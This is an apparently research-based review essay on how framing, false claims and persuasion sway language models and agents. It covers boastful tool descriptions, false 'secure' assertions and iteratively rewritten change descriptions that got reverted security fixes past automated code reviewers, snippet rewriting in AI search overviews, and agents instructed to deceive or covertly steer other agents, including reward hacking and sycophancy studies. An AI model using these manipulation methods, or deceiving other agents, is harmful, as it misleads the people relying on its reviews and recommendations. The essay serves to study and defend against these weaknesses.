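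Web pages often name their author, and the name may matter as much as the text. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) isolates the name's effect by keeping a text the same and changing its stated author. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how models check software for security flaws, reports that Shahriar and colleagues did something similar with program code. They added authors' names, task descriptions and earlier verdicts to unchanged functions, and all eight of their models were susceptible. The additions mainly changed how readily a model flagged code as flawed, and had less effect on its ability to tell flawed code from sound code.

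### Identical tools with different descriptions

An agent's choice between tools is closer to the payroll case. The agent has to choose based on each tool's name, short description and list of inputs. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools that did exactly the same thing, one with its original description and the other with an edited one.

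Before editing anything, Faghih and colleagues checked whether the order of the tools mattered. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80 per cent of tests and the second in 14 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders. An experimenter who skipped this step with payroll vendors could easily mistake an effect of search result order for an effect of wording.

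The most effective edits were confident claims. When one description said that the tool was the best for its purpose, GPT-4.1 used it 4.4 times as often as the identical alternative, and Qwen2.5-7B 3.2 times as often. Adding that the agent should call the tool whenever possible raised both ratios to more than 7, but that wording is closer to a command than to framing. Claiming that the tool was actively maintained gave ratios of 4.3 for GPT-4.1 and 1.8 for Qwen.

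Other edits worked on only one of the two models. GPT-4.1 used a tool roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as often when the description credited it to a well-known technology company, while Qwen2.5-7B barely reacted to company names or to claims about the number of users. Rewriting the description in a professional tone had little effect. Across ten models, the polished version won by 47 per cent to 44, while the version with confident claims won by 82 to 7. A smoother style seems to help a vendor little unless the text also makes claims.

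### The same code, described as safe

A claim about a security flaw is easier to check than a boast about a tool, because the flaw is either in the code or not. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether files from real software projects were vulnerable. Of these files, 247 had a known vulnerability and 250 had one that the developers had fixed. The models were asked about each file with five versions of the prompt: one neutral, two that suggested or asserted a flaw, and two that suggested or asserted that the code was secure.

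The mild suggestion that the code was secure lowered detection rates by less than 2 percentage points in four of the six models, but by 54 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23 in GPT-4o-mini. The flat assertion lowered detection rates far more, with GPT-4o-mini's falling from 97 per cent to under 4. But it states that the file has no flaw of the relevant type, which is false for every vulnerable file, so this condition tests the effects of misinformation as well as framing.

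Detection rates are also an incomplete measure, because a model can detect every flaw by flagging every file. The percentages below are the shares of files that each model flagged, calculated from the accuracy figures of Alexopoulos and colleagues.

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral prompt | Fixed files, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files, asserted secure | Fixed files, asserted secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
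| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 | 96.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 68.4 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 53.8 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 92.8 | 79.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 75.5 | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 71.2 |

With the neutral prompt, most of the models flagged nearly every file, whether vulnerable or fixed. The false reassurance made all six models flag less, but it reduced flags on fixed files more than on vulnerable ones, so the gap between the two widened in every row. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it grew from 2 points to 21.

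The researchers also read the models' explanations and found that many "correct" detections had pointed to something unrelated to the known vulnerability. Multiplying the detection rate by the share of correct explanations, Opus 4.5 identified the real flaw in about 52 per cent of vulnerable files with the neutral prompt and 55 per cent with the assertion. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures are 41 and 44 per cent. So the assertion seems to have made these two models more reluctant to raise an alarm, much as Shahriar and colleagues found, without making them worse at finding the actual flaws. GPT-4o-mini, however, correctly identified only 8 of the 247 under the assertion. Some of the lost alarms were also useful, since about a quarter of those sampled on fixed files concerned other genuine bugs.

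An outsider can't edit a reviewer's prompt, but can write the description that accompanies a proposed change to the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues undid 33 old security fixes in isolated copies of 20 real projects and submitted the changes to two automated review systems, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. With a bland description, the systems rejected 29 of them. Stock claims of expertise or correctness reversed one rejection across 264 attempts, and that reversal didn't recur when the researchers repeated the attempt. One change that had passed with the bland description failed when the description misrepresented its purpose, because the reviewer detected the contradiction.

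The researchers then had a language model revise the description after each rejection, up to ten times, and 28 of the 29 rejected changes passed review. In the remaining case, CodeRabbit flagged the same dangerous function call every time. The successful descriptions also worked in about two thirds to three quarters of repeat reviews. The code stayed the same, but the descriptions contained false claims that it was safe, including a sham mathematical proof, so the approvals can't be attributed to wording alone.

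*Trusting the Tool* also cites a benchmark by Thornton in which adversarial comments in code had no significant effect on frontier models. The benchmark had only 100 samples, too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, the result is consistent with the failure of the stock claims, and it suggests that strong reviewers often resist slanted comments that haven't been tuned against them.

### Rewritten search snippets

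Smirnov (2026) also uses repeated trial and error in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*. An AI search overview is the summary, with citations, that a search engine writes above its results. Smirnov built a simple version in which a model sees seven to ten shopping results, each with an address, a title and a text snippet, and chooses three to cite. He then trained a small model to rewrite one snippet, rewarding it when the overview cited that result.

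Training worked only when the rewriter could see the competitors' snippets as well as its own. Smirnov concludes that the overview model's preference for a snippet depends on the snippets it is compared with. The rewriter also learned to make snippets much longer, until he limited their length. With both changes, the overview model cited the rewritten snippets more often on 90 new searches.

This is weaker evidence about framing than it first appears, because the rewriter changed the facts as well as the wording. In one example, an overview had never cited a Walmart snippet about gift cards. The successful rewrites offered delivery or in-store pick-up, or mentioned that the cards have no value until activation. Both details came from other shops' snippets. Smirnov had tried rewarding similarity to the original text but dropped this because it slowed training, so the rewriter was free to change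 the facts.

He also tried three ways to get irrelevant or harmful text into the overview. When he put such text in the snippet he wanted to promote, the rewriter ignored it and produced a clean snippet. When he put it in the title instead, the overview model didn't cite the result. The third attack worked. He put an absurd and dangerous product claim into a competitor's snippet, the rewriter copied it into the target snippet, and the overview cited the target snippet. He tested these attacks on very few examples, and the third required a rewriter that copies from competing snippets.

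Training against GPT-5 mini failed altogether, although the same method worked on GPT-5 nano and two smaller GPT-4.1 models. When Smirnov shuffled parts of the search results, GPT-5 mini's citations depended more on the address than on the snippet. That may have protected it from persuasive snippets, but someone who controls a trusted address could presumably exploit this.

### When a changed answer is a mistake

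Relying on a web address is often sensible, since a known shop is more likely to deliver than an unknown one. The same goes for an author's name or a claim that someone maintains a tool. If such a cue is more common among good options than bad ones, a good reasoner should take it into account, so a changed answer doesn't by itself indicate a fault. Before calling the change an error, the experimenter has to say how well the cue predicts a good option.

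Changing the wording without changing the evidence is simplest when the material alone determines the answer. In an arithmetic problem, the word "more" is no evidence about which number is larger. Alexopoulos and colleagues similarly argue that a vulnerability is present or absent regardless of how anyone describes the code change. The description therefore doesn't affect whether a reviewer's verdict is correct, but an uncertain reviewer who sees only one file may still learn something from an honest colleague's note about the rest of the program.

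Leading questions in *Framing QA* raise a similar difficulty. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time should defer to users who are right more often. The benchmark's leading multiple-choice questions name a wrong option three times as often as the correct one, so deferring is a bad policy there. But a model that sees one question at a time cannot infer this ratio.

The ratios in the tool experiments don't show how much weight a model gives to a boast. A shopper with nothing else to go on should choose the one with the boast from two otherwise identical products every time, even if she thinks it is only 51 per cent likely to be better. A model that picks the tool with the boast seven times as often may likewise be giving the boast very little weight. To measure the weight, researchers would have to give the plain tool a real advantage, such as a lower price, and see how large it must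 be before the model switches. Smirnov's evidence of bias has a related gap. For 48 of 90 searches, the overview cited the same snippet in all seven variations of the set-up, but it would also do that if the snippet was the best one.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to judge how similar things are, while changing the order and labels of the options. Both changed the answers. The bias remained after Brucks and Toubia told the models that the order and labels were random, even though the models then had no reason to treat either as evidence. The same step would improve many other studies. For example, a researcher could tell the agent that a coin toss decided which vendor's page got the boast, and check whether the boast still helps that vendor.

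### Asking the question both ways

If the fault lies in considering only one wording, a model might do better after considering the opposite one. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, try this on questions about social stereotypes. They define framing disparity as

bias score with positive wording − bias score with negative wording,

so a model that treats both wordings alike scores zero. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B had a bias score of −13 with positive wording and 28 with negative wording, a disparity of −41. A fairness test that used one of the wordings would have missed this.

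In their method, the model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite wording, writes a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. On one stereotype benchmark, this reduced the average disparity of eight small models by 92 per cent. The improvement was uneven. For Llama 3.1 8B, the disparity on disability went from −12.3 to 0.2, but on gender only from −3.9 to −2.5. The method takes four model calls per question.

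The benchmark suits the method unusually well. Lim and colleagues used only questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct response is always "Unknown", and a model that became more cautious about everything would score well. But a payroll agent has to recommend somebody, and it is less obvious what the opposite of a vendor's page would be.

An agent could instead have a model rewrite each page in neutral language before reading it, but the rewriter may add its own slant. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that summaries by four older models changed the sentiment of the source in about 22 per cent of cases. For product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would help counter boastful language. In news interviews, neutral material became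 negative in 7 to 9 per cent of summaries.

Removing the slanted text works better where the task allows it. When Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted the descriptions, commit messages and comments, the reviewers again caught every change they had missed because of the wording. *Trusting the Tool* reports a similar result from a study called ALIBI, in which separating code from unverifiable comments protected models better than telling them to distrust the comments. A code reviewer can still do its job without the author's claims about the code, but a purchasing agent often has little besides vendors' pages to go on.

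### Training for the same answer

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer under different wordings, which is called consistency training. In general terms, it minimises

the average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)),

where x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling an answer, f is the model's answer or internal activity, and d measures how much the two differ. One version takes the model's answer to a clean prompt and trains it to repeat that answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, which makes the method cheap. It also means that a wrong answer to the clean prompt becomes the target. The models in *Framing QA* got about four in ten neutral questions wrong, and training them this way could make those mistakes harder to shift.

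Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven forms of consistency training at the UK AI Security Institute. They started with open models that they had deliberately trained either to exploit loopholes in tasks (reward hacking) or to tell users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy). They trained the sycophantic models on arithmetic exercises in which the user's answer was always right and the model always confirmed it, then tested them on exercises in which the user's answer was wrong.

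Training on pairs of clean and misleading prompts cut reward hacking by an average of 49 percentage points, and a version that matched the model's internal activity cut it by 55. The same two methods increased sycophancy by 10 and 19 points. The results behind the 10-point average varied widely, and the direction of that effect was not statistically significant, but only a quarter of the 174 runs across all seven methods reduced sycophancy.

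Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever behaviour is already stable. Their models hacked rewards in many different ways, so consistency training disrupted that behaviour, whereas sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation. They attribute the success of consistency training in earlier work to the starting models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic.

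Ordinary post-training seems to give some protection. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points on average in the pretrained Llama models, but the net change was close to zero in Meta's instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to deal with sycophancy before training for consistency, and to test the model again afterwards.

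## Experiments that argue for a false answer

A vendor's page can also contradict something the agent already knows. Suppose a payroll product can't handle staff in Canada, the agent knows this, and the vendor's page argues at length that it can. To find out how often such arguments succeed, an experimenter asks a model a question, keeps the cases it answers correctly, shows it text that argues for a wrong answer, and asks again. The result is

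misinformed rate = (questions answered correctly before and wrongly after) / (questions answered correctly before).

Unlike the experiments that kept the facts fixed, this design measures the effect of wording and false content together.

### Early tests on simple facts

*The Earth is Flat because* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) started from 1,500 easy questions, such as which biblical character a whale swallowed. GPT-4 wrote a false claim for each (Noah instead of Jonah) and several arguments for it. A simulated user then stated the claim and defended it for up to three more turns.

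The models' replies to the user did not reliably predict how they would answer the original question. In 26 to 46 per cent of conversations, depending on the question set, ChatGPT agreed with the user at least once but still chose the correct option when the researchers repeated the original question. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the question after every turn and left this exchange out of the chat history so that it couldn't influence the next turn.

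By the fourth turn, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer on 20.7 per cent of the questions it had first got right, ChatGPT on 50.1 per cent and Llama-2-7B on 78.2 per cent. Some of these switches may be due to chance, because a conversation ended at the first wrong answer and each extra turn was another opportunity for one. A model that changed its answer at random in 3 per cent of checks would have switched on 11.5 per cent of questions (1 − 0.97⁴) after four turns without any persuasion. A control conversation about the weather would measure this background rate.

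In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), Huang, Kwak and An combined each of four kinds of appeal with each of seven persuasion strategies, and GPT-4o-mini abandoned correct answers. They confirmed each change by asking the original question again "without persuasion context". Presumably the earlier messages stayed in the context and they repeated the question without adding a new argument. In a fresh conversation, the persuasion could not have caused the changed answer, because a conversation doesn't alter a model's parameters.

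### What makes a document convincing

The false claim can also come from a document instead of a user. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) examined conflicts between what a model learned in training and what it reads. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, models readily accepted outside evidence that contradicted their memory, provided it was coherent and convincing. An attacker can easily meet that condition, since another language model can write a coherent false page in seconds. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that misleading documents a model wrote from scratch did more damage than harmful content already in circulation, on both scientific and journalistic claims. Adversarial evidence also revealed large differences between models that helpful evidence could hide.

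Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied what determines a model's answer when two documents disagree. They gathered real web passages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. They then edited the passages and measured the win rates again. As a control, they added a final line thanking the reader.

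Relevance to the question affected the win rate most. Adding a single opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding references or changing the tone had little effect or lowered it. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was, and the ratings had little relation to the win rates. Asking an agent whether a page has swayed it is therefore unlikely to be very informative.

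These were 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and newer ones respond to at least some signs of credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models retrieved texts that contradicted each other. The models preferred information from governments or newspapers to information from individuals or social media. This is compatible with the older result because Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so their models had to judge credibility from the prose, whereas Schuster and colleagues varied the source itself. A preference for institutions helps an agent only if the source label is accurate, and anyone can write a page that falsely claims an institution's backing.

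### Changes of opinion over long contexts

Agents now work for hours and accumulate far more text than a four-turn chat contains. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position before and after ten rounds of discussion with another model. The models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. Each pair discussed every topic three times.

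After an open debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B in about a quarter. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. Claude changed its tool choices more often than its stated position (40.0 per cent against 24.9), while GPT-5 changed them less often (40.6 against 54.7). Most changes in stated position came in the first few rounds, but tool choices kept shifting as the conversation got longer.

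These figures can't be read as error rates, because moral dilemmas have no established correct answers. Claude often refused the doubtful requests and argued that they were harmful, so GPT-5 may sometimes have changed to a more cautious answer. The figures also include any changes due to chance.

In another experiment, six models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, with nobody trying to persuade them, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2 per cent of them and the other five models on 7 to 18 per cent, generally in the direction of the text. When the models did their own web research on the same subjects, the changes fell to between 2 and 11 per cent. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the research agent keeping short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. This suggests that agents may change their positions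 less if they store less of what they read.

They also tried to find out which sentences were responsible. Across three conservative texts and ten survey topics, Grok 4 changed its position in 90 per cent of cases. The figure was the same when they blacked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic, and when Grok 4 read only those 200 sentences. They conclude that a text's general slant matters more than its specific information, but the experiment doesn't settle this, because either part of the text was enough and a long book has plenty of related sentences beyond the first 200.

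### Evidence, authority, repetition and emotion

Xu and colleagues compared four ways of defending a false claim: giving reasons, citing the speaker's credentials, appealing to feelings, and repeating the claim. Across five models and four sets of questions, giving reasons produced the highest misinformed rate in 15 of the 20 comparisons, and citing credentials did in the other five. But the reasons included many made-up findings. The case for Noah cited recent research on extinct whales. A model that accepts such an argument may be responding to what looks like new evidence, and it would be right to do so if the evidence were real.

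Repetition is a cleaner test because restating a claim adds no evidence. For ChatGPT, three restatements multiplied the misinformed rate by 1.4 to 1.7. GPT-4's rate rose by a similar or larger factor, but it started so low that the researchers call the model nearly immune. Some of the increase could come from the chance slips described above. Still, the results suggest that a weaker model might give an article extra weight because it has been reprinted.

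Geng and colleagues compared five techniques for changing opinions. "Norms" means telling the model what most people think or approve of, and "elite cues" means citing support from high-status people. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model changed its stated position.

| Model | Information | Values | Norms | Empathy | Elite cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 65.7 | 64.4 |
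| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 29.3 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 22.8 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 42.2 |

Information worked best on GPT-5 and elite cues on DeepSeek, while GPT-OSS responded almost equally to every technique. Even for a single model, the ranking can change with how agreement is measured. When GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100, appeals to values moved its rating most, by 35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for information. In the tests of action, the choice of technique made no statistically significant difference to GPT-5 or Claude. I expect an attacker would gain more from knowing which model they face than from choosing the best kind of appeal.

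Emotional appeals can sometimes get a model to accept a false claim. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek V3.2 resists the claim that the Earth is flat, then accepts it once the user makes it a matter of personal trust. This single example doesn't show how often such appeals succeed. The paper defines a belief as core to the extent that other beliefs depend on it, and beliefs about navigation and time zones depend on the Earth's shape. If a model calls the Earth flat but still gives the correct time in Tokyo, little may have changed beyond its stated answer.

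### Agents that persuade other agents

When several agents work together, much of the text that each one reads comes from the others. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations of small social networks with 18 to 42 agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they read and posted for ten rounds about one of 55 policy statements. After each round, the researchers gave every agent a seven-option question and calculated

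belief = Σ pₖ × (k − 1) / 6,

where pₖ is the probability the model assigned to option k. The result runs from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour).

With a single agent arguing for the statement, 69 to 83 per cent of the others moved towards it by at least 0.1 in the four sparser networks, but only 22 to 52 per cent did in the densest. When a second agent argued the opposite, average beliefs ended near the position the model took without discussion. But more than half of the GPT-4o agents swung back and forth from a neutral start, and a quarter ended up opposed, compared with 4.5 per cent when only the supporter posted.

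An agent saw about 50 posts from each side over a run. In the contested simulations, the researchers' regression associates those posts with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent. Agents that weren't told to persuade anyone also passed on the opponent's message, with a smaller effect. A monitor that read only the agents' messages would have missed most of this, because agents announced a reversal of opinion in fewer than 1 in 500 messages.

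The uncontested simulations are harder to interpret. Most agents moved towards the lone persuader, but the number of its posts that an agent saw did not reliably predict how far it moved. Perhaps further posts make no difference once one-sided posts fill the feed. The set-up may also have contributed, because each agent's prompt described its current stance, so an early shift could persist through later prompts. The researchers also assigned the starting stances, so the agents were moving away from positions they had just been given, not ones the model had learned in training.

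In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested whether a speaker's rank makes an argument more persuasive. They simulated conversations between unequal partners, such as a principal and a teacher, in which either the senior or the junior partner tried to persuade the other. GPT-5 judged whether the attempt succeeded. Seniority raised the success rate in all six models. The increase was about 6 percentage points in the three smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3-Med. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate rose from 20.5 to 26.6 per cent. The increase was 3.7 points in GPT-4.1, 2.5 in GPT-5 and 1.6 in Llama 3.1 70B.

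Vijjini and colleagues interpret this as authority bias, which larger models may resist better. But the same model played both partners, and a model playing a principal may argue more confidently than one playing a teacher. To measure deference alone, an experimenter would have to keep the persuader's words fixed and change only the job title.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models in *Inter-Agent Influence*. They instructed one agent to influence another by persuasion, deception or coercion, and the targets in most of the experiments were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. When the target had to approve or reject requests that deserved rejection, the instruction to persuade raised the approval rate by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 31 for deception and 6 for coercion. The influencing agent could try again after a refusal, but the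 comparison runs stopped at the first decision, so part of each increase may come from the extra attempts.

Agents given the persuasion prompt were told not to fabricate, but 57 per cent of their conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5 per cent without the prompt. The increase was still 18 points in an analysis that excluded conversations with false claims or other breaches of the instructions. This suggests that honest argument can also work, although excluding conversations after the fact makes the comparison less reliable.

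In a negotiation over meeting times, the persuading agent got its preferred slot in 36 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent when it negotiated fairly. But another 35 per cent of runs ended without a meeting, often because Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a compromise and the persuader turned it down. When the agent used deception, it got the slot in 70 per cent of runs, and only 13 per cent ended without a meeting.

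Smith and colleagues also had pairs of agents do machine-learning research together while one secretly tried to steer the other in an unproductive direction. The share of targets that changed direction rose by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to steer another copy of itself. Some attackers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had little or no measurable effect.

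The targets recognised threats more easily than any other kind of pressure. When a target rejected a request after a threat, it named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and usually added that this had no bearing on its decision. False claims contained nothing so obvious to object to, so an agent that resists threats in a test could still be easy to deceive.

### When changing the answer is right

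A model that never changed its answer would have a perfect misinformed rate of zero but would be useless for research, since the point of retrieving text is to learn what the model doesn't know or has wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time from memory, that web pages are right 95 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. They disagree in two situations:

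model right, page wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent of questions

model wrong, page right: 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of questions.

When the page and the model disagree, the page is right in 9.5 of every 14 cases, or 68 per cent. With no other information about the page, the model should always adopt the page's answer, which raises its accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent. If an attacker replaces one page in ten with a false one, the pages are right 85.5 per cent of the time overall, but in only 40 per cent of disagreements. The model should then keep the answer from its memory instead.

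To do better than either blanket policy, a model has to tell good arguments from bad ones. A model that yields mostly when it was unsure may be doing so, since outside evidence should count for more in those cases. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B, which tended to keep the answers it had initially given with high confidence. Moral judgements show a weaker version of it. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), Huang, Kwak and An report that models were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion when their reasoning had switched between ethical theories as when it had been stable. Yielding when unsure helps only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and an attacker can pick subjects on which it doesn't.

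Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, debated ChatGPT on reasoning problems to see whether it would keep a true answer when given invalid arguments against it. They urge caution about findings that models improve with feedback. If a test contains only correct feedback, the user objects only to wrong answers, and a model that gives in to every objection will seem to be learning from criticism.

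*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations of several turns, on questions of knowledge and safety, to push a model either from a right answer to a wrong one or from a wrong answer to a right one. With equal numbers of each, a model that always yields and a model that never yields both score 50 per cent. A model can score higher only if it distinguishes correct persuasion from incorrect persuasion.

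### Training for resistance and openness

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) turned the same idea into a training method. It compared three versions of a model: one trained only to resist wrong arguments, one trained only to accept right ones, and one trained on both. On a balanced test, resist-only training helped against misleading arguments but destroyed the model's ability to accept correct ones. Accept-only training generally did the reverse. The version trained on both had the best overall accuracy, and training data from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters also improved one with 70 billion.

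Balanced training also helped models work together. When Llama 3.1 70B discussed questions with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy of their final answer depended on which model spoke first. After balanced training, the pair did well in either order. When the training went in only one direction, the order still mattered and the team did worse.

These results give a reason to distrust any defence tested only against false arguments. Xu and colleagues, for instance, added a system prompt that warned ChatGPT about malicious users and told it to check its memory before replying. The misinformed rate fell considerably, but the warning might also make a model dismiss a user who is right. Consistency training carries a similar risk, since it can make a model stick to a wrong first answer. More recently, Huang and colleagues found that current methods of making models robust have substantial limits,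 which vary by model.

Training on equal numbers of sound and misleading arguments doesn't determine how often an agent should yield to an argument, because the model may learn a degree of suspicion that suits that mixture. In the worked example, the best policy reversed when the pages' accuracy fell from 95 to 85.5 per cent, and an agent comparing payroll vendors will meet a very different mixture from one that looks up tax law. An agent that does both tasks well would have to adjust its trust to the kind of page it is reading. To teach this, a training set would have to vary the share of misleading arguments along with visible signs of their source.

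## Tests of agents that browse, buy and use tools

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what the model would read, but an agent that browses chooses for itself. It may never open the payroll vendor's page, or it may open only that page, and this can matter as much as how persuasive the page is.

Mistakes also affect later steps. If the agent believes the vendor's false claim about staff in Canada and writes it in its notes, it may later rely on the note, which no longer shows that the claim came from the vendor. The outcome is then a purchase, a report or a tool call. Purchases are easy to score by checking whether the product is in the cart, but someone has to read a report closely to find out what went wrong.

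Roughly, a planted text succeeds with probability

P(agent reads it) × P(it sways the agent, once read) × P(nothing later corrects the mistake).

If the three factors have invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, a slanted page succeeds in 16 per cent of runs, although it would succeed 40 per cent of the time if the model received it directly. But agents read many pages. If each of 20 slanted pages had an independent 5 per cent chance of misleading the agent, at least one would do so in 64 per cent of runs. Experiments on agents fix some of these factors and leave others to the agent, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

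### One extra line on a product page

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, come close to testing the effect of framing alone on an agent. Their software edits the pages of a mock online shop before the agent sees them. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must put the better product in the cart. It can click, scroll and switch tabs, and it writes out its reasoning before each action.

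The software adds one short line below a product's title. The ten possible lines fall into five kinds: expert recommendations, signs of popularity such as "best seller", scarcity, drawbacks such as a newer version being available, and incentives such as free shipping. Each line is tested with 50 pairs of products, and is placed on the first product, the second or neither, which makes 1,500 set-ups. The researchers ran 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and recruited 30 people to make the same 1,500 choices.

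An added line changed the human participants' choices by 9.9 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4, a higher rating by 5, and the order of the products by 4. Cherep and colleagues report that the agents' responses to these four influences were often three to ten times as large, and the largest exceeded 90 points.

The 90-point range covers all four influences together, including price, which a shopping agent ought to respond to, so it doesn't measure the effect of a boast alone. An agent that always bought the cheaper of two equally good products would show the largest possible effect and be right every time. Some of the added lines also give a real reason to choose, since free shipping makes a product cheaper and a ban on returns makes it riskier. One of the scarcity lines ends with a command to buy now. The lines about best sellers and limited editions are closer to the payroll vendor's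 boast.

Comparing these effects with effects on people also requires care, because people have different tastes and a weak cue sways only those who were nearly undecided. Copies of one model share the same tastes, and the researchers ran most of the models at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable. If a cue changes one copy's choice between two products, it will probably change almost every copy's choice. A large effect can therefore come from a slight preference. The vendor gains as much as it would from a strong preference, since thousands of copies with the same slight preference would all buy its product.

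In the original pairs, prices could differ by up to 50 per cent and ratings by up to 10 points out of 100, so the added line had to compete with real differences. The experiments with identical tools had no such trade-off. In two further sets of pairs, the researchers removed much of it by equalising the ratings, or both the ratings and the prices.

An agent's choices can also change after it reads something that isn't about the products. Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) found that shopping agents filled worse baskets after reading distressing stories. Emotion doesn't seem to affect every decision, though. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test in which players learn from wins and losses which choices pay off, induced emotion had no significant effect on agents' decisions on average, although anger made agents less sensitive to penalties.

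### Arguments about an unrelated subject

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, tested whether changing an agent's opinion affects how it does a later task. For example, someone might persuade an agent that universities should abolish tenure before it researches payroll software. The researchers used three small models, GPT-4.1 nano, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and claims about subjects such as tenure, online privacy and the risks of settling Mars.

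The agent first states which of two opposing positions it prefers. It then reads one sentence of at most 28 words that argues for the other, using one of five tactics, such as citing authority or evidence. Next, it states whether it agrees with the new position, restates that position in its own words and gives a consideration it would apply if the subject came up again. The researchers ask for its opinion once more, then give it either a programming problem or a web research task that requires visiting at least five sites.

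Many agents changed position, but many also did so without persuasion. In a separate test, the researchers put eight general-knowledge questions between the exchange and the final check. GPT-4.1 nano showed a lasting change of position in 52 per cent of runs without a persuasion tactic and 63 to 69 per cent with one. Llama changed position in 87 per cent of runs without a tactic and 66 to 81 per cent with one. Without the no-tactic runs for comparison, Llama would have seemed easy to persuade with almost any argument.

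The agents' changed opinions had no clear effect on their work. The pooled differences between persuaded and unpersuaded agents were not statistically significant on either task in any of the three models. Jeong and colleagues also gave the agents one of six working styles, such as "concise" or "curious", and the differences varied considerably between styles. The researchers suggest that opposite effects cancel out in the average. But results for small groups also vary by chance, and the pattern differed between models. With the neutral style, for example, persuaded agents did shallower research than unpersuaded ones in two of the models and deeper research in the third.

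The later version of the paper gives more detail on web research. The table shows averages per run.

| Condition | Runs | Searches | Pages visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 150 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Neutral exchange | 150 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion | 750 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Persuasion, opinion changed | 491 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Persuasion, opinion unchanged | 259 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Prompt assigns neutrality | 250 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
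| Prompt assigns belief | 250 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
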